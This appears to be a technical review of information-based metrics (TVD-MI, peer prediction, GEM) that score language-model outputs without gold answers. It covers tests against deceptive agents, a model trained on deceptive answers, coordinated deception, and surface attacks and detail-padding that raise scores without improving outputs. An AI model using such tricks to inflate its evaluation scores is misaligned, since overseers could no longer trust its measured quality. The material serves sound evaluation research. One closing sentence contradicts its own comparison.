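### A preregistered test in ten domains

Robertson and Koyejo registered their hypotheses before running the main study, which covered two sets of translations, seven sets of summaries and one set of peer reviews of machine-learning papers. They used 29 or 30 agents in each domain. Almost all were GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, and the peer-review set also included real human reviews.

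The researchers sorted the agents into two groups. Good-faith agents did the task faithfully or changed only the style, for instance by summarising in poetic language. Problematic agents distorted the content or put in little effort. One had to alter numbers, places or outcomes while keeping the story plausible, and another had to summarise a whole article in three bullet points of at most five words.

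GPT-4o-mini served as both the critic and a conventional AI judge, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of the question asked, not the model. One version of the judge could see the original material (the paper calls this a judge with references), but the other version and the critic could not.

Robertson and Koyejo preregistered the effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' mean scores in standard deviations. Their target was at least 0.5. They later added AUC, which here is the chance that a pair of faithful outputs scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic output. The table averages their results by type of task.

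| Task | d, TVD-MI | d, judge with source | d, judge without source | AUC, TVD-MI | AUC, judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (2 domains) | 3.20 | 3.02 | −0.19 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Summaries (7 domains) | 6.42 | 4.11 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Peer review (1 domain) | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| All ten domains | 5.31 | 3.51 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

TVD-MI reached the target in all ten domains, the judge with the source in nine, and the judge without it in four. (The paper's text gives six domains for the judge without the source and a mean effect size of 5.20 for TVD-MI, but its table supports four and 5.31.) The judge without the source had negative values in three domains, which means that it preferred the problematic agents there.

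That judge was not given the article, so it had almost no way to detect that a summary had changed the number of flooded homes. The critic wasn't given the article either, but it had another agent's summary, which is indirect evidence of what the article contained. Much of TVD-MI's advantage over this judge may come from that evidence. Its advantage over the judge that had the article is more impressive.

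The effect size of 5.31 is very large, but it compares whole groups of agents, which averages out much of the error in individual comparisons. The AUC of 0.73, which is only moderately good, measures how well TVD-MI ranks single pairs of outputs. A developer could therefore rely on TVD-MI more for comparing agents over many tasks than for deciding whether to accept one particular output. Robertson's follow-up supports this, since TVD-MI separated faithful agents from problematic ones with an AUC of 0.97 after averaging each agent's scores over 200 medical papers, compared with 0.75 for single pairs.

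The AUC comparison is weaker evidence than the effect sizes because the researchers added it during the analysis. It may also suit TVD-MI better, since its task is the same as the critic's, classifying pairs. But each of the judge's scores combined its verdicts on one output against all the others, so it drew on more comparisons than TVD-MI did.

The judge with the source still had the larger effect size on a set of literary translations (3.50 against 3.08) and on medical summaries (8.14 against 6.53). When Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the study with the larger Llama model, the judge's lead grew on both the translations (4.74 against 1.85) and the summaries (9.68 against 6.71). But they repeated it only in these two domains, where the judge was already ahead, so the results don't show whether a stronger model would also close the gap in the other eight.

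The study's gold measure labeled each output good or bad based on the instructions given to the agent that wrote it, not on human ratings. Some of these labels are debatable. In peer review, for example, an agent that obsessed over notation and another that demanded unreasonable extra work both counted as good-faith. The results show that TVD-MI detects agents instructed to distort or skimp, which is a narrower finding than agreement with human ratings.

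### Four surface attacks

To test resistance to gaming, the researchers altered outputs in one domain, summaries of Reddit posts, without making them better. They flipped the case of every fifth character, added a fixed run of Xs, changed the formatting and inserted short tags, or placed short codes at regular intervals.

| Measure | d before | Average change in d | AUC before | AUC under the four attacks |
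|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 7.23 | −1.48 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Judge with source | 2.70 | −0.77 | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Judge without source | 0.05 | −0.10 | – | 0.46 to 0.51 |

TVD-MI's effect size fell more than either judge's in absolute terms, but it started much higher. Its worst result, about 5 after case flipping, was still nearly twice what the judge with the source achieved without any attack. TVD-MI lost about 21% of its effect size, compared with 29% for that judge.

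The paper's abstract compares TVD-MI's results under attack with those of judges that scored close to 0.50, the level of guessing. Only the judge without the source scored that low, and its effect size on these summaries was 0.05 before any attack, so the attacks can't explain its failure. The judge that saw the source is a fairer comparison. It averaged 0.61 under attack, against 0.73 for TVD-MI.

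However, TVD-MI's raw score rose under all four attacks, by 0.07 on average and by 0.11 for the inserted codes. These increases were small, but they count as gaming because the outputs had not improved. The data-processing inequality means that fixed padding and flipped letters cannot raise the true mutual information, so the critic's estimate must have changed. The researchers computed the tags and codes from each output's context, so these may have raised the true mutual information. If that context included the source, two summaries of the same post would carry matching codes, which would be valid evidence of a common source.

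All four attacks were fixed in advance, and Robertson and Koyejo say that they don't amount to an attacker who adapts to the critic.

### Why peer review was hard

On peer reviews, the AUC for single pairs was 0.544, barely better than guessing. Even after averaging over 100 papers, the AUC for whole agents in Robertson's follow-up was only 0.646.

The scores of individual agents suggest why. Faithful reviews scored 0.901, low-effort reviews 0.894 and reviews that misreported the paper's results 0.893. Human reviews scored only 0.818, and reviews that misdescribed the paper's method scored 0.758. If a review mentions the right dataset and the name of the new algorithm, the critic can match it with another review of the same paper even if it misreports the results.

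The two-step process for writing the reviews probably made this worse. Each agent first took notes on the paper, and the low-effort agent's notes had to be extremely brief. Every agent then turned its notes into a full review with the same headings, including a summary of the paper. Even brief notes would usually name the topic, which may be all the critic needed.

Robertson and Koyejo attribute the difficulty with peer review to compression, since a review is about a twentieth of the length of the paper. They had predicted that performance would fall steadily as outputs got shorter relative to their sources, but it rose to a peak at a ratio of about 11 to 1 and then fell. That fall depends heavily on peer review. The next most compressed domain, a set of very short news summaries with a ratio of 18.5 to 1, had an effect size of 6.69 and an AUC of 0.77, both among the best in the study. The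 task itself is a more likely explanation than compression. A review is supposed to assess its source rather than repeat the contents as a summary does, and the critic checks only for signs of a shared source.

### Padding an output with detail

The main objection to TVD-MI is that an agent could raise its score by packing its output with details from the source, whether or not the reader wants them. Robertson and Koyejo concede this but did not test it. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent such padding, because the agent is taking more material from the source rather than reworking a finished output.

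The theory even favours padding. A summary is derived from the article, so by the same inequality, it cannot share more information with another agent's output than the full article does. Robertson and Koyejo prove that honest reporting is an agent's best strategy, but in their proof an honest report contains everything the agent received. For an agent that summarises articles, that would mean copying out the whole article.

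In the earlier example, a set of concise summaries scored 0.75. Suppose the agents add every name, date and place they can find. The critic might then correctly identify 98 of 100 real pairs and 95 of 100 shuffled ones, raising the score to 0.93 even though the summaries are now tedious to read. The critic's instructions encourage this by directing it to look for shared details and for "overlapping information that would be unlikely if from different sources". An obscure street name fits that description better than the main point of the story, which other stories might share.

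The score can't go above 1, so padding stops raising it once the critic recognises every pair, but removing the padding doesn't raise it either. The ceiling may also give little protection in training, because the algorithm used in the rubric experiments divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores. If those scores are close together, a padded answer that scores only slightly higher can still have a large effect on the model.

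A length limit would help, because each useless detail would take up space, but the agent could still choose the most recognisable details over the most important ones. Robertson and Koyejo suggest task-specific constraints, a more capable critic or extra quality checks. Each of these requires some of the judgement about quality that their question was meant to avoid.

We do not know how quickly a model would discover padding. Neither the original study nor Robertson's follow-up trained an agent to raise its TVD-MI score. Xu and colleagues later compared the measure with other text metrics, but they also used fixed tricks.

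### Agreement on a wrong answer

TVD-MI measures how faithfully outputs preserve recognisable information about their source, not whether that information is correct, important or well presented. In the study's test on news summaries, those that hinted at conspiracies not found in the article scored 0.623, almost as much as the human-written ones, at 0.636. Faithful AI summaries scored 0.702. The human summaries may have scored low because they were much shorter, averaging 43 words against 106, which gave the critic fewer details to match. The conventional judge did worse even though it was given the article, scoring the conspiracy summaries 0.703 and the human ones 0.234.

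An output can score well without agreeing with the majority. In the talk *Measuring Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson (2026) stresses that the measure rewards overlap, not popular opinions. Two reviews that discuss the same experiment in detail are easy to match even if one recommends accepting the paper and the other recommends rejecting it, but the score is little help in judging which recommendation is right.

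Agents that make the same mistake can also score well. *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs* (Robertson, 2026) describes 50 agents that had to work out how long a scientific journal took to reach decisions after the third review. Of the 36 that finished, 31 counted from the third review and found a median of 45.3 days. The other five counted from the first review and got about 69 days. A variant of TVD-MI, based on 15 yes-or-no questions about the agents' work, detected the split but could not show which group was right. Settling that required knowing the journal's policy, which counts from the third review. If all 36 agents had counted from the first review, a critic would have matched their reports just as easily, and only a check against the policy would have exposed the error.

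## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

Same-source comparison reduces each pair of outputs to a yes-or-no verdict. Peer prediction gives a finer signal by measuring how much one agent's answer helps predict another's. Neither method needs a known correct answer. Economists developed peer prediction for product reviews and opinion surveys, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to score and train language models.

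### Paying people for honest reports

A review site can't check whether a diner enjoyed a meal. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) proposed paying each customer according to how well their review predicts a later customer's review. The customer submits only the review, and the payment system works out what somebody with that opinion should expect the next reviewer to report, as Miller and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). It then scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating their true probabilities.

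Suppose a new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and 80% of diners enjoy a good restaurant but only 20% enjoy a bad one. A diner who enjoyed the meal should estimate a 68% chance that the next diner will enjoy theirs, and a diner who didn't should estimate 32%. If the site scores each review by the logarithm of the probability it implies for the actual next review, a diner who enjoyed the meal expects −0.63 for an honest review and −0.90 for a false one. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying while everyone else is honest.

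The site must know those percentages in advance. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Each answer earns

log(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted),

and respondents also earn a score for accurate predictions.

A puzzle in Qiu and colleagues' conference slides shows why this helps. It asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a turn, but it is tempting to answer three. Suppose 30% of people answer "four" and 70% answer "three", while their average predictions were 20% and 80%. "Four" then scores log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or 0.41, and "three" scores −0.13. People who know the answer can guess that many others will get it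 wrong, but people who answer "three" have little reason to expect "four".

### The log-probability score

Qiu and colleagues do not ask the agents for predictions. Instead, a separate language model, which they call an expert although it can be much weaker than the agents, makes them. In each round, one agent's answer is the source and another's is the target. The expert estimates the target's probability with and without seeing the source, and the source earns

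log P(target given source) − log P(target).

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.02 to 0.10, the source scores log 5, or 1.61. Raising it to only 0.022 scores 0.10, and lowering it to 0.01 scores −0.69. The agents take turns in both roles, and each agent's final score is its average as a source. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the expected score is Shannon's mutual information between the two answers.

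The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, and shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, followed by the new question and Alice's answer. The program then supplies Bob's actual answer and records the probability the expert assigns to it, so the expert never writes or grades anything. For the other estimate, the program removes all of Alice's answers from the prompt.

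The answers are usually 300–1,000 words long and include the agent's reasoning, which accounts for most of the score, so small effects can add up. If Alice's phrasing makes each of 400 tokens in Bob's answer 1% more likely, she earns about 4 points, more than for the fivefold increase above. Showing the expert Bob's earlier answers in both prompts should remove some of this effect, because the expert can already use them to predict how Bob writes.

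Peer prediction took 20–80 GPU hours to score two 8-billion-parameter models on about 37,000 questions, using a 7-billion-parameter expert. An AI judge the same size as the expert needed 10–30 hours to grade one such model. Peer prediction therefore costs less than human review, but not less than an ordinary AI judge.

### What the honesty theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that if all participants answer honestly and all experts report their true probabilities, nobody can expect to gain by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. An honest answer is the one a participant privately holds, whether or not it is correct.

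The proof first considers one agent altering its answer. The expert's predictions of the other agents' answers then become less accurate on average, or at best stay the same, because the agent's expected loss is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The proof then uses the data-processing inequality to show that if all the agents alter their answers, the answers share no more information than before, though they may share just as much. For example, if every agent reversed every yes-or-no answer and the expert knew it, they would all score the same as if they had answered honestly.

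The theorem compares an agent's honest score with the score it would get by lying. It does not guarantee that an honest agent outscores a deceptive one. With only two agents, an expert whose probabilities are consistent must give both the same score. Suppose the source in the earlier example had a probability of 0.10 by itself. The probability of both answers is then 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. With the roles swapped, the target raises the source's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.50, also a fivefold increase. If an honest agent outscores a deceptive one in a two-agent test, the difference must come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities, which the theorem doesn't cover.

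The theorem also assumes that all agents and experts share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Models with different training data won't satisfy this exactly. Qiu and colleagues therefore prove a weaker version for agents and experts whose priors come at random from a common population. Honesty is then nearly an equilibrium if the number of agents and the number of experts are each at least

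(16 × K ÷ ε) × log(K ÷ ε + A ÷ δ).

Here ε is the most that anyone could expect to gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and A is the number of possible answers. K measures how strongly answers depend on one another and how much the priors differ. For a question with four options, suppose nobody gives any option less than a 1% chance, which makes K at most about 9.1. Limiting the gain to 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes about 7,500 agents and 7,500 experts. The formula is a worst-case bound, so smaller pools may work, but the theorem guarantees little for a pool the size of the one in the main training experiment, which used four agents and one expert.

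### An equilibrium that training may not reach

Honesty can be an equilibrium without being the only one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, notes that in the original peer-prediction method, equilibria in which reports carry no information can yield rewards at least as high as honesty does.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two agents that answer a series of yes-or-no questions and learn from their payments. They proved that for every payment rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds, some "no-regret" learning methods never settle on honesty. A method is no-regret if no fixed strategy would have earned noticeably more in the long run. In the proof, the agents follow a prearranged sequence of reports and ignore what they observe.

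The positive result is for a rule that gives a point for agreement on the same question and subtracts a point for agreement across different questions. If two agents always say "yes", each gains one point and loses one. Under this rule, a family of learning methods does converge, but either to honesty or to both agents reversing every answer, which earns the same score.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried using Prelec's score as a reward in reinforcement learning to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user's stated opinion. A 3-billion-parameter model answered each true-or-false question 64 times and predicted how people would answer. Training reduced the share of answers that changed under user pressure from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. On three of the four other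 models, results on these questions changed little and did not always improve.

Two of the 26 training runs collapsed, and the model gave the same answer to every question. Once all 64 responses agree and predict agreement, they all score zero, so the algorithm has no better answer to reinforce and the model stays collapsed. The collapsed models also looked perfectly resistant to user pressure because they never changed their answers, and only a check against the correct answers exposed the problem.

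The strength of the honesty guarantee did not predict which rewards worked. Robust BTS, a variant of Prelec's method with a guarantee for groups as small as three, did not reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum, with a weaker guarantee, worked about as well as the original. Rewarding only the accuracy of the model's predictions also worked, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues cannot explain this, and ran each configuration only once. They also stress that their theorem ranks expected rewards and does not prove where training will end up.

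### Restoring a model trained to deceive

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had told to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

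This recovered most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 subjects. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure, but the experiment applied only mild pressure. The pairs were fixed before training began, so the model couldn't try new answers, see their scores and learn what else the expert rewarded. The pressure was also mild because three of the four copies that produced the pairs were honest. The same training hardly changed an undamaged model, so the results support using the method to repair deception, but not to improve a normal model.

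In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger models generally scored higher. Average scores in each subject had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy, but the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Another experiment compared honest agents with copies told to write false but convincing answers. When the agents were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, AI judges were worse than random guessing at telling them apart. Peer prediction did better as the gap in size grew, and still worked when the agents were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through RLHF without being told to.

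### Do weaker experts really do better?

Qiu and colleagues explain this trend by comparing the expert to a juror who must predict a defendant's answer with help from an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference. Honest help scores much higher than misleading help when the juror is weak and relies on the informant.

In the researchers' own results, the score's advantage for good answers reverses as the expert improves. If the explanation above were complete, the advantage should only shrink towards zero. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness.

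| Parameters in expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Greater independence from the informant can't explain that. The best judge's scores had a higher correlation with correctness than those of the best peer-prediction expert. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but this limits the correlation only slightly. If half the answers were correct, scores were evenly spread and every correct answer outscored every wrong one, the correlation would be 0.87.

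Their tests on pairs of honest and deceptive agents also show no simple effect of expert size. Averaged over six agent models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert scored the honest agent higher on 74% of questions, the best result of any expert. The figure was 70–73% for the three smallest experts, 62% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert and only 58% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert. When the agents were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the 3-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive agent higher on most questions.

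The 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert also picked the honest agent 75% of the time when the agents had only 0.5 billion parameters. Under the juror explanation, an expert so much stronger than the agents should have struggled. Since a consistent expert would give both agents in a pair equal scores, these results may depend more on quirks in each expert's probabilities than on its size. Developers would need to test candidate experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, and test them for accuracy as well as deception.

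### Errors that models share

Like same-source comparison, peer prediction can reward agents that make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate. Using more accurate models may therefore make the remaining errors harder to detect.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.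 At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote was wrong on about 14% of questions that at least one model had answered correctly.

These studies measured agreement and voting, not peer-prediction scores, but a correct minority can also score lower than a wrong majority under peer prediction. Suppose four agents give the same wrong answer and one gives the right one. Before seeing any agent's answer, the expert assigns a probability of 0.6 to an agent giving the wrong answer. This rises to 0.8 after the expert sees another agent give the wrong answer, and falls to 0.3 after it sees one give the right answer. Each wrong agent then has an average score of 0.04, while the correct agent averages −0.69. This doesn't contradict the honesty theorem, which concerns expected scores over many questions.

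The correct agent could score higher if its reasoning revealed the trap, because an explanation of why the circle turns four times might help an expert predict that others will say three. The expert has to make that prediction here, whereas respondents make it themselves in Prelec's method. Qiu and colleagues did not test how agents in a correct minority score. Shared misconceptions could explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, although the researchers suspect that differences in priors make the method weaker outside science and mathematics.

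*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing answers by consensus among different models worked better than having a single model check its own candidates, on all seven benchmarks tested. This is compatible with the Colombian result, because a model that checks its own work is easier to beat than the best model available.

### When most agents deceive

Agents could also coordinate on false answers. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive agents in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive agent scored lower than the honest agents, but two or three scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest agents still scored higher when two agents were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. When the researchers instead tested whether an agent would have scored higher by switching to honesty, the small expert's scores favoured honesty overall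 in every group.

Peer prediction therefore does more than count similar answers, at least with some experts. A further test supports this: weaker experts kept their advantage when there were equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents from three model families. But the deceptive agents were following similar instructions, not learning to cooperate, and Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion.

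### Training models on one another's answers

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the log-probability score to train three small models together on mathematics. The models answered each question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the target. Each earlier answer received a score r for how much it raised the target's probability, as estimated by the model that wrote that earlier answer.

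After five rounds of training, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. The method beat training on answers chosen by majority vote. On one set, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 21.4% to 25.5%, while majority-vote training left it at 20.2%. This suggests that models can learn from their peers without labels, despite their shared errors. However, the gains levelled off over the five rounds, and the models trained on the test questions, though without the correct answers.

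However, the score did not act as a reward. Each of the earlier models trained on its own answer, with the size of the update multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 + e^(r/3)).

An answer with a score of 3 received a weight of 0.27, and one with a score of −3 received 0.73. The formula used by Feng, Zhang and colleagues makes a model more likely to repeat its own answer, most strongly when that answer was least helpful, although they describe the larger updates as moving the model towards the group's answer. The improvement may come from practice at reading other models' solutions, or from training the last model on the final answer. Either way, the experiment does not show what happens when a model learns to maximise its peer-prediction score.

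## A head-to-head trial of text metrics for accuracy and resistance to gaming

Same-source comparison and peer prediction both estimate how much information two texts share, but their inventors tested them on different data and against different gold measures. In *Scoring Rules!* (August 2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues ran the same tests on metrics from both families and on ordinary AI judges. Every metric in the trial scores an output by comparing it with a reference, a second text about the same task. The reference may be an expert's answer or another person's attempt.

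### Three tests on seven datasets

The first test measured agreement with human ratings, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. In the second, the researchers damaged an output and checked that its score fell. In the third, they embellished an output without adding information and checked that its score did not rise. They counted only statistically significant changes.

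Three of the seven datasets contain reviews. One has 300 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and the other two have 534 and 165 reviews that students wrote of one another's work. Two datasets contain summaries (800 news summaries from SummEval and 50 summaries of opinions). The last two contain answers (320 long answers on general topics and 400 on medicine). Correlations come from the four datasets in which people had rated individual outputs, which are both sets of student reviews, the news summaries and the medical answers.

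The researchers damaged outputs by, for example, deleting every other sentence, reversing the opinions, or swapping in a text about a different task. They also replaced outputs with "surface reports", which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote after seeing only a paper's abstract, the opening of a news story or the question. They applied each edit only to the datasets it suited, which gave 37 degradation tests.

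The 30 manipulation tests used gentler edits. One added fixed, meaningless sentences. Another had a model rephrase the text; it was allowed to reorganise a review but not to add facts or change its stance. Others made the opinions sound stronger, or shifted them towards positive, negative or neutral.

### Four choices behind an information-based metric

The designer of an information-based metric has to choose a kind of mutual information, a way to estimate it, the unit of text to compare, and a source of predictions. Three earlier metrics differ in these choices.

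*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduced GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. GEM uses the same log-probability score as Qiu and colleagues, with a language model calculating the reference's probability token by token, with and without the output as context. Two texts in the same style help predict each other even if they have little else in common, so GEM first has another model rewrite both in a standard style. On the smaller set of student reviews, this rewriting raised the correlation with an instructor's grades from 0.30 to 0.43.

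A variant called GEM-S also shows the model a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, in both calculations, so that repeating it adds little to a review's score. The contents of the synopsis can change the ranking. Several large models outscored human reviewers of ICLR 2023 papers when the synopsis was only the abstract, but human reviewers came first when it also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated.

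*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM). The trial used a version that doesn't need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. A model splits the reference into separate judgements and rates how far the output supports each one, from −3 for strong contradiction to 3 for strong support. If an output strongly supports "the sample is too small", weakly supports "the writing is clear" and contradicts "the proof is correct", its score is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Each rating stands for a change in log-probability, though Lu, Xu and colleagues say it is not an accurate estimate in general.

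TVD-MI, the same-source measure, is based on a yes-or-no question about whole texts. It subtracts the answer for an unrelated reference from the answer for the matching one, whereas GEM and GPPM use only the matching reference.

| Metric | Kind of information | Estimation | Unit of text | Source of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Shannon | Direct | Tokens | Token probabilities |
| GPPM | Shannon | Direct | Statements | A model's answers |
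| TVD-MI | Total variation | Contrast with unrelated text | Whole text | A model's answers |
| New metric | Total variation | Contrast with unrelated text | Statements | A model's answers |

Token probabilities work only with tokens, which leaves twelve combinations, nine of which had not been tried before the trial. Some performed very poorly. Replacing GEM's direct estimate with a contrast changed its correlation on the smaller set of student reviews from 0.475 to −0.355, although both formulas estimate the same quantity in theory. This is probably because the direct formula uses the logarithm of a probability ratio, while the contrast subtracts the ratio itself, so one badly overestimated ratio can dominate the result.

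### Checking one statement at a time

The most successful new combination applies TVD-MI's contrast to single statements. It works in four steps:

1. Take the output, a reference for the same task and, usually, four references for other tasks.
2. Have a model split each reference into statements that make one claim each.
3. Ask the model whether the output supports each statement.
4. Subtract the average share of statements supported in the unrelated references from the share supported in the matching one.

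Suppose the output is a summary of the flood story. The reference makes four statements: the river burst its banks, 40 homes flooded, the main bridge closed, and the council opened an inquiry. The summary supports three of the four, or 75%, because it omits the bridge closure. The four unrelated references have five statements each, and two of them mention a council inquiry. The summary therefore supports 20% of the statements in those two and none in the others, an average of 10%. Its score is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

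Removing the number of homes from the summary lowers the score by 0.25, to 0.40. Removing the mention of the inquiry lowers it by only 0.15, to 0.50, because the summary then also stops matching the unrelated stories. Generic remarks add less to the score than specific ones, and a polite introduction adds nothing.

Splitting a text into statements loses some information, such as how the claims fit together, but checking one statement is easier for a model than judging whether two long texts describe the same thing. It also takes more judgements. Scoring one output against five references of eight statements each takes 40, though a small model can make them. The trial used Claude Haiku 4.5.

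### How much an edit can gain

The data-processing inequality limits what an edit can gain to twice the estimation error, and the proof takes one line. Let I be the true information that the outputs share with their references and S the expected score, and let I′ and S′ be the same quantities after an edit. If the expected score is never more than ε away from the truth, then

S′ ≤ I′ + ε ≤ I + ε ≤ S + 2ε.

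The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle step uses the inequality. Suppose the true information is 0.60 and ε is 0.05. The original might score 0.55, and an edit that reduces the true information to 0.58 could score 0.63, a gain of 0.08 for a slightly worse text. An edit that removes more than 0.10 of true information must lower the score.

For unfamiliar text, ε may be large. A model that judges ordinary reviews accurately may make much larger errors on repeated headings, strange tags or phrasing it has rarely seen, and optimisation tends to produce such text. Lu, Xu and colleagues call the corresponding assumption behind GPPM strong.

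The limit can be tighter for metrics that use the total-variation contrast, because their expected score never exceeds the true information, whatever the text. S′ is therefore at most I, and an edit can gain no more than I − S, the information that the critic missed in the original. Unfamiliar text no longer affects the limit, which may still be loose. If nearly every output contains enough detail to identify its task, the true information is close to 1, so outputs that score 0.65 on average could gain almost 0.35.

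The inequality also assumes that whoever edits the output learns nothing about the reference. Best-of-n selection breaks this assumption because the scores depend on the reference, so picking the highest-scoring output uses information about the reference.

Errors can also lower the score of good work. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, shows that a critic that is the best possible for one set of texts may stop being the best when the texts change. The score can then fall even though the new texts contain as much information as before, so a good answer in an unfamiliar style could lose marks.

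### What the judges rewarded

The researchers chose the three information-based metrics with the best correlations for the editing tests, so they left out GPPM. The table gives each metric's lowest and highest correlation across the four rated datasets, followed by its failures.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) | Degradation tests failed (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
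| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 18 | 4 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 19 | 5 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 20 | 5 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 to 0.53 | 26 | 10 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 7 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

The judges agreed best with people but failed most of the manipulation tests. In one of the larger failures, making reviews more positive raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. The two kinds of metric differed even when they used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which served both as a judge and as the critic in the statement-level metric. When the researchers made the opinions in ICLR reviews more neutral, the score Haiku gave as a judge rose by 0.59 standard deviations, while the statement-level score fell by 0.19.

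Rephrasing raised the judges' scores in 22 of 28 tests, while padding with meaningless sentences raised them in only 7. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) also describes a language-model scoring system that padding hardly affected. Restating the scenario from the question made answers 77% longer but left the average score effectively unchanged, and repeating the whole answer lowered it.

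The count of failures assumes that none of these edits improved the text. That is doubtful for rephrasing, since a reorganised review may be easier to follow. *Scoring Rules!* aims to measure only how much information a text conveys, and it describes no human check that the edits left quality unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, had six graduate students compare 500 pairs of original and edited answers for accuracy, coherence and completeness. Without such a check, some of the judges' 18 to 26 failures may be reasonable responses to better writing. A rise of more than one standard deviation for a more positive opinion is harder to defend.

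### How competitive is the new metric?

Xu, Lu and colleagues describe the statement-level metric as "competitive" on agreement with human ratings. That is true of some datasets and not others.

| Dataset | Statement-level metric | GEM | Haiku as judge | All four judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student reviews (534) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Student reviews (165) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.63 |
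| News summaries | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| Medical answers | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The new metric can fairly be called "competitive" on both datasets. On medical answers, it did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini and worse than the other three judges. On the smaller set of student reviews, it came close to the weakest judge. With only 165 reviews, a correlation of 0.47 has a margin of error of about ±0.12.

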